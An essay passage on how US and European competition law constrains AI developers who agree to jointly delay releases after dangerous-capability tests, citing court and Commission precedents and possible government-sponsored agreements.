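A and B might both prefer to wait if they could agree on it. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, others should pause related work too. But such agreements are legally risky, because American and European competition law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, which a joint delay would do.

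Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court refused to consider whether that was true. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. By analogy, AI companies that agreed never to exceed a common minimum safeguard could be breaking the law even if they believed the minimum was adequate.

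Company A can still refuse a release on its own, publish its policy and hope that company B does the same. B can see the delay and independently decide to wait. The antitrust risk starts when they discuss release dates, or when an outside evaluator that works with both shares one company's plans with the other. A public promise to wait if B waits is less risky than a private deal, but regulators could treat it as an invitation to collude. Sharing test methods or warning each other about a dangerous flaw is usually much safer, because both companies remain free to launch.

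Governments could remove most of this obstacle. A law that required every developer to wait until its safeguards met a standard would make an agreement between A and B unnecessary. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. If A's board overrides a refusal because it expects B to launch, the board could at least ask the government to arrange a delay that binds both companies.
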